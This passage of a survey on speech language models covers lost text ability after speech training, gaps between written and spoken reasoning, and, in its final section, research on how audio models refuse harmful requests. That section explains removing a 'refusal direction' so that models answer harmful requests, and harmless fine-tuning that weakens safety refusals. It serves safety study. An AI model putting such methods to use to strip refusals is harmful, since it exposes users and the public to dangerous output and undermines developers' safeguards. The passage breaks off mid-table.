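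Every task in Speech-IFEval includes a recording, so some of these failures might disappear if the prompt were text alone. The results establish that training a model to take in speech can damage instruction following, but they can't show how much more damage comes from training it to speak, because none of the models in the table generates speech tokens.

### Which weights matter for text

To find out what changes inside the network, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, estimated how much each weight contributes to the model's handling of text. They define the importance of a weight $\theta_i$ as the change in the model's loss $L$ when that weight is set to zero. Testing billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so they used an approximation that needs only the gradient:

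$$
I_i(\theta)=\left|L(\theta)-L(\theta\mid\theta_i=0)\right|\approx\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\,\theta_i\right|
$$

A weight gets a high importance score if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it. To check the scores, the researchers removed 3% of the weights in an eight-billion-parameter model and measured its perplexity on text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. It rose from 3.12 to 3.19 when they removed the least important weights, to 5.47 when they removed random ones, and to about 260,000 when they removed the most important ones. The important weights lay along particular rows and columns of the weight matrices, so a fairly small part of the network seems to account for much of its language ability.

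They then trained models with one and eight billion parameters to answer spoken questions in text, following the first stage of LLaMA-Omni's training. Before training, the weights most important for text were in the later-middle layers of the smaller model and the earlier-middle layers of the larger one. After full fine-tuning, the smaller model's most important weights were in much earlier layers. The larger model kept roughly the same pattern, but every layer became less important for text. In both models, the middle and last few layers became less important.

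Wang, Zheng and colleagues infer that this shift is the main cause of the decline in text ability. Two methods that kept the pattern closer to the original also reduced the decline. On written questions from Web Questions, full fine-tuning lowered the larger model's accuracy from 58.7% to 55.7%. Accuracy fell only to 57.6% when the important layers learned more slowly, and to 56.7% with LoRA. Both methods also limit how far the weights move overall, so the benefit may not come from preserving the pattern.

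The accuracy scores fit the explanation less well. The smaller model shifted far more, yet it lost only 0.7 points on one set of written questions and 2.4 on the other, while the larger model lost 4.7 and 3.0. A drop in importance also does not necessarily mean damage. The importance score depends on gradients, which tend to shrink as a model fits its training data, and the researchers computed it on a sample of that data. A better test would be to restore the original weights in the affected layers and check whether accuracy recovers.

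### Tokens missing from the new data

Han, Song and Park (2026) ran a test of this kind on text models in *A Deafening Silence*, freezing one group of weights at a time during training. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes to that group must have contributed to it. They trained six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on Korean text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting English and code. In the five models whose training remained stable, 31% to 51% of the forgetting came from output embeddings of tokens that were rare or absent in the Korean data. Freezing these embeddings did not reduce how much Korean the models learned. Freezing an equal number of weights in the layers between the input and output embeddings removed at most 12% of the forgetting.

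An output embedding is a vector $w_t$ that the model keeps for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, the model multiplies its current hidden state $h$ by every $w_t$, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities $p_t$. If the correct token is $y$, the gradient for each vector is

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=\left(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y]\right)h
$$

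where $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so it raises the score of the correct token and lowers the rest. A token that never appears in the new data is never correct, and each step pushes its score down a little further.

The push is tiny because $p_t$ is close to zero for such a token, but Adam, the standard optimiser, magnifies it. Adam divides the running average of a weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, $\epsilon$, normally $10^{-8}$. A constant gradient of one millionth therefore moves the weight about 0.99 of a full step, and a gradient a thousand times larger would hardly move it further. With $\epsilon$ at $10^{-4}$, the small gradient would move it only 0.01 of a step.

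Han and colleagues tested the explanation by making this change for the output embeddings alone. The change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable settings with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and the models learned Korean about as well as before.

How much a model forgot depended largely on what the new data contained. Han and colleagues measured the share of tokens in the old kinds of text that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For a model with 410 million parameters, this share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. Forgetting, measured as the rise in average prediction loss, was 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively.

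When the new data used familiar English vocabulary, forgetting came mainly from the inner layers of the network. This may reconcile the finding with the parameter-importance study, whose models learned to answer spoken English questions in English text. Their training data contained many ordinary text tokens, so most of the damage should be in the inner layers.

### Does speech-only training meet this condition?

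Applying Han and colleagues' finding to voice models is an inference, because they did not study speech. If a developer adds speech tokens to a backbone's vocabulary and then trains it only to predict them, no text token is ever the correct answer. The share of missing text tokens is then 100%, compared with 63% for Korean, and every training step would lower the scores of the entire text vocabulary.

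In *Ichigo*, Dao, Vu and Ha (2024) created nearly this condition by adding 512 sound tokens to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and first training it on sound tokens alone, using 16,000 hours of speech. Its MMLU score fell from 69.4% to 42.1%, and its mathematics became too poor to score. They then trained it on mostly spoken instructions with written answers. Its MMLU score recovered to 63.1%, and to 63.8% after a short final stage of training.

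Instruction data of this kind could hardly have retaught so much general knowledge, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the network after the first stage, but the model could not use it to produce text. Lowered scores for text tokens would explain this, but so would disrupted inner layers that further training could quickly repair.

If speech training lowered the scores of all text tokens equally, their ranking would stay the same. The model might produce speech tokens where text belongs, but blocking those tokens would restore its written answers. Lasting damage requires training to lower the scores of some text tokens more than others, or to change the inner layers as well.

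An experiment on speech recognition suggests that the inner layers matter more. In *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR*, Takagi, Washizaki and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to turn a small text model into a recogniser that transcribes speech as it arrives. The model needed a new token meaning "wait", which shared one softmax with the text vocabulary. After training on English recordings, it gave this token 77% of the probability even on plain text, and its text perplexity rose from 59 to about 480,000. Excluding the token and rescaling the other probabilities brought perplexity down to 47,000, still almost 800 times the original. A version that predicted waiting separately did slightly better, at 43,000, so competition from the new token caused only a small part of the damage.

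*MOSS-Speech* reports a similar result for a model that generates speech. When the developers added speech tokens to the text vocabulary of Qwen3-8B and trained all the weights, its MMLU score fell from 76.6% to 61.0%. Giving speech its own final layers and output embeddings raised the score only to 62.1%, so most of the loss must have come from elsewhere, probably the layers that text and speech still shared. Freezing the text weights during the first stage of training helped more.

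The output-embedding account may thus explain part of the collapse under speech-only training, but it explains less in most single-stream models. Their developers usually mix text into the training data, so common words still appear, though symbols used in code and formulas may be rare. Moshi and Kimi-Audio also have separate output layers for speech tokens, so training them to predict a speech token doesn't lower the scores of text tokens.

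### From speech training to preference training

These results come almost entirely from supervised or continued training, which usually changes a model more than preference training does. Moshi learned to speak from seven million hours of audio, while its preference training made one pass over 93,490 pairs. Forgetting tends to grow with the amount of training. In Han and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.044 to 0.076 as the training data grew from 40 million to 160 million tokens. *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (2026) reports milder forgetting than expected in models further trained on speech, and suggests the small data set was the reason.

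The loss function matters too. In supervised training on speech tokens, every example pushes the missing text tokens down. DPO treats the two answers in a pair in opposite ways. For a text token $t$ that appears in neither answer, the change in its output embedding is proportional to

$$
-\left(\sum_{i\in y_w}p_{t,i}\,h_i-\sum_{j\in y_l}p_{t,j}\,h_j\right)
$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the positions in the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The preferred answer pushes the token down and the rejected one pushes it up, so the two effects partly cancel. In GRPO, answers that score above and below average oppose each other in the same way. Preference training should therefore do less of this particular kind of damage, even with speech tokens in the loss, though nobody has tested this on a voice model.

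The shared layers have no such protection, and the losses on VITA-Audio under full-token DPO suggest that a short run can still do harm. Adding supervised examples to preference training, as Chen and colleagues' hybrid method does, also brings back the one-sided push wherever text and speech tokens share a softmax.

It is also unclear whether VITA-Audio lost any abilities during preference training. Chen and colleagues graded its written answers to spoken questions, so a lower score could mean that it reasoned worse or that it understood speech less well. Asking the same checkpoints the same questions in writing would distinguish between these explanations.

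## The gap between text and speech in knowledge and reasoning

A voice model can fail to say an answer it can write, even with the same weights and the same spoken question. Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data*. They continued training a nine-billion-parameter text model on speech and text, then played it general-knowledge questions from three collections. The model answered in writing and, separately, in speech with no text stream to guide it.

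They also varied the amount of interleaved training data, which they made by replacing short spans of ordinary web text (about ten tokens on average) with the speech tokens for the same words. A small model predicted those tokens directly from the text, so nobody had to record or synthesise any audio.

| Interleaved data (tokens) | Web Questions, written / spoken (%) | Llama Questions, written / spoken (%) | TriviaQA, written / spoken (%) | Average, written / spoken (%) |
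|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 / 0.1 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 1.0 / 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 25.4 / 9.3 | 60.0 / 37.0 | 26.9 / 11.7 | 37.4 / 19.3 |
| 200 billion | 29.7 / 13.3 | 63.0 / 44.0 | 31.3 / 18.7 | 41.3 / 25.3 |
| 600 billion | 32.2 / 15.9 | 64.7 / 50.7 | 39.1 / 26.5 | 45.3 / 31.0 |

Even with the most interleaved data, the model scored 14 points lower when it answered in speech than in text. Its spoken score was about half its written score at 100 billion tokens and about two-thirds at 600 billion. Knowledge from text therefore reaches the speech tokens, but slowly and only with a lot of data. The model trained without interleaved data had almost no gap between its spoken and written scores, but only because it could hardly answer spoken questions in either form.

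### Models that write while they speak

Most single-stream models can use a text stream to support their speech. The chatbot that Zeng and colleagues built from their model can either write its reply before speaking it or speak directly. GPT-4 graded transcripts of its speech on a ten-point scale. Writing first raised the score for factual knowledge from 3.20 to 4.70, and for general questions from 3.18 to 3.69. Voice quality did not change, scoring 4.33 on an automatic measure in both cases.

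The gap between written and spoken answers can nearly disappear when text guides the speech. The base version of MiMo-Audio, which alternates five text tokens with five short patches of speech, scores 69.5% on SpeechMMLU when it hears a question and writes the answer, and 69.1% when it speaks the answer. For typed questions, it scores 72.5% with written answers and 71.5% with spoken ones. Its developers trained it on over 100 million hours of audio. Its accuracy with spoken answers, to both spoken and typed questions, stayed negligible until about 0.7 trillion training tokens and then rose sharply.

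A multiple-choice answer requires little speech, though. *MiMo-Audio* also reports two harder tests of models tuned for conversation, both with spoken questions. Big Bench Audio tests reasoning, and MultiChallenge Audio tests instruction following over several turns.

| Model | Big Bench Audio, written (%) | Big Bench Audio, spoken (%) | MultiChallenge, written (%) | MultiChallenge, spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
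| MiMo-Audio-Instruct | 72.9 | 60.2 | 15.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 70.2 | 67.2 | – | – |
| Kimi-Audio | 59.4 | 51.0 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.2 | 53.6 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 50.9 | 47.5 | 13.6 | 8.1 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 44.8 | 42.7 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

MiMo-Audio-Instruct has the best written score on Big Bench Audio and the largest gap between written and spoken scores, 12.7 points. Qwen2.5-Omni, which generates speech in a separate module, scores almost as well in speech as in text. This design difference can't fully explain the gaps, since GLM-4-Voice generates both outputs with one network and loses only 2.1 points in speech. The MultiChallenge gaps are weaker evidence because the scores are consistent with a test of only 198 conversations, in which MiMo-Audio-Instruct's five-point gap would amount to ten conversations.

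These scores don't show whether MiMo-Audio-Instruct wrote worse text when it also had to speak, or wrote good text but spoke something different. The second is possible because earlier tests gave very different results for how closely its speech follows its text.

### A matched comparison of text, speech and both

In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) trained three versions of one small model to find out what a text stream contributes. All three started from the same 270-million-parameter text model and learned from the same recordings. The text-only version was trained on transcripts, the speech-only version was trained on speech, and the speech-text version generated both, with the text 160 milliseconds ahead of the speech.

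Models this small answer few questions correctly, so the test was to continue a passage after hearing or reading its first three seconds. A speech recogniser transcribed the spoken continuations, and a text model with seven billion parameters judged how plausible each continuation was. The score is a perplexity:

$$
\text{genPPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_{\text{ref}}\left(c_t\mid r,\,c_{<t}\right)\right)
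$$

Here $r$ is the opening, $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the tokens of the continuation, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the judging model assigns to each token. Lower scores are better. The table uses openings of the same kind as the training data.

| Training data | Text-only | Speech-text, its text stream | Speech-text, its speech | Speech-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text in synthetic voices | 31.4 | 54.0 | 48.3 | 230.4 |
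| Varied recordings | 30.2 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 186.5 |
| Audiobooks | 36.2 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 160.9 |

Adding the text stream closed between 64% and 78% of the gap between speech-only and text-only models, measured in log-perplexity. The text stream accounted for most of the remaining gap, about 70% on varied recordings and almost 90% on audiobooks. The voice followed its text fairly well, but the text was less coherent than the text-only model's. This may be partly because a small network had to use some of its capacity to predict sound.

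Training on text as well as speech lowered perplexity more than adding speech alone. When Chou and colleagues raised the training data from 10,000 to 45,000 hours, the speech-only model's perplexity on varied recordings fell from 182 to 149, while the speech-text model reached 53 with only 10,000. Llama-Mimi, a published speech-only model, also reaches 53, but with more than sixteen times as many parameters and 240,000 hours of speech.

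With the text stream, the similarity of the continuation's voice to the speaker's fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on the same recordings, and predicted audio quality fell from 3.19 to 3.07 out of 5. Low perplexity also doesn't mean that a continuation is true, since a fluent falsehood can score very well. The experiment shows that text makes speech more coherent, which is necessary for correct answers but doesn't guarantee them.

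### The input gap on harder problems

Hearing a question instead of reading it lowers accuracy even when the model answers in writing, and the loss can grow when a problem takes several steps. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, compared voice models answering spoken questions in writing with their text backbones answering typed ones. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 3.1 points below its backbone on average across six tests of everyday knowledge and light reasoning, and 19.7 points below it on three levels of mathematics.

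| Mathematics level | Backbone, typed questions (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken (%) | Kimi-Audio, spoken (%) | TextPro-SLM, spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 82.1 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 81.4 |
| High school | 81.3 | 62.6 | 59.7 | 77.8 |
| College | 80.4 | 47.8 | 30.4 | 69.6 |

The backbone does about equally well at all three levels, so the college questions aren't simply too hard for it. Something about the voice models makes them do worse as the questions get harder.

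Hearing may not be the only cause of these gaps. Like the Modality Recovery Rate, they also reflect any changes that later training made to the voice model. On one of the six easier tests, Kimi-Audio beat its backbone by 14.8 points while listening to speech, which cannot be a benefit of hearing the question. Without that test, Qwen2.5-Omni's average gap on the easier tests is 4.7 points instead of 3.1, and the growth in the gap looks slightly smaller. Cui and colleagues also capped the token budget at 512 for the mathematics tests, which would hurt any model that writes longer solutions.

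TextPro-SLM's backbone doesn't have to decode speech, because a recogniser gives it a transcript and one vector that summarises how the speaker sounded. Its developers measured an average gap of 0.7 points on the easier tests and 5.0 on mathematics, which suggests that the form in which speech reaches the backbone causes much of the loss. Training also matters, because the gap on the easier tests rose to 13.3 points without the training examples written by the original backbone. TextPro-SLM answers only in text, so these results don't cover the gap between text and speech output.

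A cleaner test is to give the same model each question in both text and speech. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, again with written answers. When the questions were spoken, Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell by 3.3 points on SpeechMMLU and by 12.8 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. About three-quarters of the BBH loss came from one type of puzzle, in which the model must work out whether a person is telling the truth from a chain of statements about who lies. Accuracy on these puzzles fell from 89.6% to 52.0%, close to chance. On puzzles about following directions, the model did equally well in text and speech.

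Other models don't show the same growth in the input gap as tasks get harder. With speech input instead of text, MiniCPM-o lost 7.0 points on SpeechMMLU and 7.7 on BBH, while Qwen2-Audio lost 43.1 on SpeechMMLU and only 2.2 on BBH. A model that reasons badly from text has few points to lose when the input is speech, so the gap may grow with difficulty only in models that reason well from text.

Mishearing explains at most part of the loss. When Hsu and colleagues transcribed the BBH questions and gave the text to the same model, the model recovered 7.5 of the 12.8 points lost. But the same procedure lowered the SpeechMMLU score by 11 points, even though the recogniser made fewer errors there. Transcription changes both the words the model receives and how the question and its options appear in the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

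### Similar representations, different answers

Hsu and colleagues then looked inside the network for the point where spoken and written questions part ways. They matched each text token to the stretch of speech that expresses it and compared the hidden states with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the matched speech and text states, each with its average subtracted,

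$$
\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}
$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 when the two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities among themselves, and 0 when their patterns are unrelated. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o it was high in a broad band of middle layers, much as in the small sample behind MOSS-Speech's design.

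But similar representations did not lead to the same answers. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers read off the probability $q_\ell$ that the network would give each possible answer if it stopped there, and computed the margin of the correct answer $y$ over its strongest rival:

$$
m_\ell=q_\ell(y)-\max_{c\neq y}q_\ell(c)
$$

Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 of 1,000 BBH questions correctly only when they were typed and 107 correctly only when they were spoken. Over the last six layers, the margin was larger on average by 0.135 with typed input for the first group and by 0.230 with spoken input for the second. Speech and text therefore separate late in the network, after the middle layers have brought them close together.

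The 107 questions also matter because the test's 12.6-point gap is the difference between two much larger groups, the questions answered correctly only in text and those answered correctly only in speech. Speech changed whether the answer was right on about a third of the questions.

The late margins show where the answers diverge but can't show why, because the researchers chose the groups by their answers. In a separate experiment, they kept the input fixed and made late-layer attention to speech more concentrated. This pushed the scores of two answer codes further apart, regardless of which was correct. Attention in those layers therefore affects how strongly the model favors one answer, but the experiment did not show that concentrating it makes the model more accurate.

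Simple changes to the audio helped a little. In one version of the test, playing the question 1.2 times faster corrected 61 of the 178 answers that were right from text but wrong from speech. Overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, so the faster audio must have made other answers wrong.

These models did not reason equally well from speech and text, which suggests that shared middle layers are not enough to carry an ability from one form to the other. The same may be true of preference training. A refusal learned from typed requests could fail on spoken ones even when the network represents both in much the same way, although this study included no tests of refusals.

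### What VERA can and cannot show

Much larger gaps appear in VERA, the benchmark that Lin and colleagues used to measure the Voice Reasoning Gap. It has 2,931 questions adapted from five text benchmarks: 115 competition problems, 1,107 questions that require searching the web, 161 graduate science questions, 548 questions about details in a long document and 1,000 short factual questions. A language model removed questions that depend on diagrams or require the listener to remember too much, and rewrote the rest to be spoken aloud.

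| System | Mathematics (%) | Web (%) | Science (%) | Long document (%) | Facts (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime (voice) | 6.1 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 9.3 | 27.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o (text) | 10.4 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 12.2 | 37.5 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5, low effort (text) | 74.8 | 12.3 | 42.2 | 80.8 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5, high effort (text) | 63.5 | 16.4 | 50.3 | 90.5 | 49.5 | 54.0 |
| LiveAnswer (cascade) | 59.1 | 13.0 | 31.7 | 0.2 | 31.0 | 27.0 |

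The size of the gap depends on which text model is used for comparison. In mathematics, the voice model, GPT-realtime, trails GPT-5 by 68.7 points but trails GPT-4o, an older text model from the same company, by 4.3 points, or about five problems out of 115. GPT-4o worked only in text, so most of the 68.7 points must come from differences between the two text models, such as GPT-5's ability to reason at length before answering. The text models could also search the web, where answers to past competition problems are easy to find, while the results do not list GPT-realtime as having that ability.

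Lin and colleagues suspect that streaming causes the gap. A text model can try an approach and abandon it before answering, whereas a voice model must start talking almost at once and cannot take back what it has said. Their own test does not support the simple idea that longer thinking improves accuracy. Audio Flamingo 3, an open model, took 15.1 seconds to respond in its thinking mode instead of 2.4, and its average accuracy went from 1.7% to 1.5%. But it scored zero in mathematics in both modes, so the result may reflect that model's limits more than the value of thinking. An experiment with a stronger starting point gave a very different result.

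### Reasoning before and between stretches of speech

The text stream of a voice model normally contains only the words it is about to speak. *STITCH* by Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adds reasoning text that the model never speaks. The simplest approach is to write all the reasoning before answering, but this leaves the user waiting, so *STITCH* has the model generate its reasoning while the audio plays.

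Chiang and colleagues started from GLM-4-Voice, which alternates 13 text tokens with 26 speech tokens. Each group of 26 speech tokens makes about two seconds of audio. On their GPU, the model generates about 80 tokens a second, or about 160 while each two-second chunk plays. The next chunk takes 39 tokens, which leaves about 121 for reasoning, and they set the limit at 100.

In the speaking-first version, the model generates 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, and the user starts to hear the answer. While that audio plays, the model writes up to 100 tokens of reasoning, then the text and speech for the next part of the answer. The cycle repeats until the reasoning is finished, and then the model completes the answer. The reasoning-first version runs the same cycle but begins with a block of reasoning.

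Each version was trained on about 400,000 examples and tested on five sets of spoken mathematics problems, of which GSM8K is the hardest.

| Version | Tokens before the first sound | Average of five sets (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice, original | 39 | 53.1 | 29.0 |
| Trained without reasoning | 39 | 63.0 | 35.7 |
| All reasoning before speech | about 400 on GSM8K | 79.1 | 64.9 |
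| STITCH, reasoning first | 139 | 78.7 | 58.7 |
| STITCH, speaking first | 39 | 78.0 | 56.7 |

At 80 tokens a second, the full-reasoning version would take about five seconds to produce its first stretch of speech on GSM8K, and the speaking-first version about half a second. The speaking-first version kept nearly all of the average gain but lost eight points on GSM8K. It can speak first because its opening words usually just restate the question.

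The versions with reasoning were also trained on more text, which could have improved them even without reasoning at test time. To check this, Chiang and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, then switched reasoning on or off by instruction. With the same weights, reasoning raised the average from 67.4% to 77.5%, and GSM8K from 37.3% to 62.2%. This is strong evidence that the voice model could solve many of these problems but needed to generate reasoning to do so.

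The answers depend on the model's hidden text reasoning. Accuracy rose when the researchers replaced this reasoning with that of a stronger text model, and fell when they used that of a weak one-billion-parameter model. The reasoning made little difference on factual questions, which require recall more than inference.

All of these scores come from the text stream. Transcripts of the speech score about 3% to 6% lower, so some output gap remains even with the reasoning. The method suits problems whose reasoning is not much longer than the answer, and the researchers removed training examples whose reasoning would have lasted longer than the speech. On GSM8K the reasoning took about 320 tokens, short enough to fit within the spoken answer, but a competition problem with 3,000 tokens of reasoning would need about a minute of speech. If the answer were shorter, the model would have to fall silent,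 pad the answer or stop reasoning early.

### Answers that suit the ear

Listeners want short answers in plain words, but a model without hidden reasoning can only work through a problem in the answer itself, so shortening the answer can remove steps the model needs. *STITCH* shows how separate reasoning eases this conflict. On GSM8K, the version trained without reasoning used 60 text tokens per answer and got 35.7% right. The speaking-first version used 62 and got 56.7% right, because it also generated 335 tokens of reasoning that the user never heard.

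Using separate models for reasoning and for wording the spoken answer can also lower accuracy. In LiveAnswer, the cascade that Lin and colleagues built for VERA, GPT-5 does the reasoning and a second, faster text model rewrites the result to be pleasant to listen to. LiveAnswer scored 59.1% in mathematics, against 74.8% for GPT-5 in text. On the long-document questions, it scored 0.2%, against 80.8% for GPT-5. Many of those questions require the exact wording of a passage, which the second model paraphrased.

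Lin and colleagues also attribute most of the loss in mathematics to the narrator, which sometimes contradicted the reasoning it was supposed to convey. However, LiveAnswer also received its questions through a speech recogniser, so some errors may have arisen before GPT-5 began reasoning. Grading GPT-5's reasoning before the narrator rewrote it would show how many correct answers the rewriting lost.

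## Where refusal is decided and how audio fine-tuning weakens it

Shared layers alone don't guarantee that a refusal carries over, so it helps to know which part of the network refusals depend on and whether text and speech outputs both pass through it. Two 2026 studies come closest to answering this. One removed a signal linked to refusal from different parts of several audio language models, which take in speech and usually answer in text. The other trained such models on harmless recordings and found that they refused less. Both scored only written answers, so applying their results to spoken answers is an inference.

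### The refusal direction

Researchers give a model many harmful and many harmless requests and record its hidden state at the end of each prompt, just before the answer begins. At layer $\ell$, let $\mu^{(\ell)}_H$ be the average for the harmful requests and $\mu^{(\ell)}_B$ the average for the harmless (benign) ones. The refusal direction is the difference between the two, scaled to length one:

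$$
r^{(\ell)}=\frac{\mu^{(\ell)}_H-\mu^{(\ell)}_B}{\left\lVert\mu^{(\ell)}_H-\mu^{(\ell)}_B\right\rVert}
$$

To remove the direction from a hidden state $h$, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$
h'=h-\left(h\cdot r^{(\ell)}\right)r^{(\ell)}
$$

If removing the component along this direction makes the model less likely to refuse, its refusals depended on that component. The opposite test is to add the direction, which can make text models refuse harmless requests.

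The formula can't separate refusing from recognising harm, because a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two in three text models. At the last token of the user's request, hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers then asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm, and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". A model can therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still comply.

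Models also refuse for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a refusal direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, from harmful requests to questions that lacked necessary information. The directions overlapped only partly, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A result about the direction for harmful requests may therefore not apply when a voice model declines for another reason.

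### Removing the direction from audio models

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, removed a refusal direction from one place at a time in five models to find where refusals of spoken requests depend on it. The models were Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5. In each, an audio encoder feeds a text backbone that already has safety training. A projector or similar connector converts the encoder's output into vectors the backbone can process. They excluded a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing to begin with.

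A synthetic voice read 588 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. For four of the models, the researchers tested the direction on categories of harm that they had not used to compute it. They measured the model's preference for refusing from its first output token alone:

$$
G(x)=\log\frac{P_{\text{refuse}}(x)}{P_{\text{help}}(x)}
$$

Here $P_{\text{refuse}}(x)$ is the total probability the model gives, after hearing request $x$, to tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "I'm" and "Sorry". $P_{\text{help}}(x)$ is the total for tokens that usually open a helpful answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". Before any change, Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on harmful requests was 6.85, a margin at which refusal openers are about 940 times as likely as helpful ones. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average to −0.25, where helpful openers are slightly more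 likely.

The effect depended strongly on the layer. When Foo and Lee removed the direction at layer 8, the margin fell by only 0.10. It fell by 2.51 at layer 14 and by 9.19 at layer 17, the largest drop. At layer 26 of the 28-layer backbone, the drop was still about half that size. The other four models also showed their largest effects in the middle or later layers of the backbone.

Removing the corresponding direction at the projector changed Qwen2.5-Omni's margin by −0.013, no more than removing a random direction did. Removing a set of 16 directions there changed it by −0.14. Silencing the encoder's output entirely lowered the margin by 4.7, so the audio still affected the margin. Foo and Lee therefore limit the null result to the directions they tested. The projector could carry the relevant information in a form that no small set of directions captures.

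When Qwen2.5-Omni processed spoken requests, removing a refusal direction computed from typed requests had 99% as large an effect as removing one computed from speech. For typed requests, the direction computed from speech had 73% of the effect of the one computed from text. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a cosine of 0.974 between the same model's directions for typed and spoken requests. Qwen2.5-Omni thus seems to handle harmful speech largely with the refusal behaviour its backbone learned from text.

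Other models may not work this way. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, added directions computed from speech to Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio to try to make them refuse more. On one set of spoken requests, Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with one direction and to 90.8% with another. The first increase is less surprising because that direction pointed from harmful to harmless, the opposite of a refusal direction. The second pointed from requests the model had answered to requests it had refused, so it should have reduced harmful answers. A direction based on a written refusal sentence lowered the rate to 10.8%. Kimi-Audio showed the same pattern, with smaller changes from the second direction.

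### Dependence on a layer and the decision itself

Foo and Lee stress that they found where the margin depends on the direction, and that the network may compute the refusal elsewhere. At layer 8, the direction already separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet removing it there had little effect. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. Later layers may compensate when the direction is removed at only one layer, but removing it at layer 15 alone had a large effect, so the experiment doesn't settle whether they do.

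Part of the measured effect may also come from phrasing, because the harmful requests were natural commands while the harmless ones came from templates. When the researchers recomputed the direction with naturally phrased harmless prompts, the fall at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. It was still far larger than the fall at layer 8, so this check supports the effect's location more than its size. All the speech was synthetic, and the model may have used an internal transcript of it.

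A lower margin did not reliably produce a harmful answer, either. The last column below gives the share of original refusals that became harmful answers after the removal.

| Model | Harmful requests refused before (%) | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75 |
| Voxtral | 60 | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49 |
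| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24 |
| Ultravox | 83 | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0 |

Starting margins explain some of the variation. Subtracting the change from each model's starting margin leaves Ultravox at about 5.4 and DeSTA2.5 at about 2.2, which still favor refusal, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral fall below zero. These estimates are rough because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. Voxtral ends lower than Qwen2.5-Omni but complies less often, so something after the first token must matter too. Audio Flamingo 3's figures are less comparable with the rest because the researchers computed its direction from the same 41 prompts they used to measure the change in its margin.

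### Training on harmless speech

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on ordinary spoken questions and answers. They used four datasets: factual questions from native English speakers, similar questions in synthetic accents, multiple-choice questions, and questions with written-out reasoning. They did not use the reasoning dataset for Kimi-Audio. They froze the audio encoders and trained only the backbones, using LoRA.

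They then played the models 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and had a classifier label the written answers. The middle column covers three random samples of different sizes from the first dataset. The last column gives the highest rate after any of the audio training runs.

| Model | Harmful answers before (%) | After training on random samples (%) | Highest rate after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
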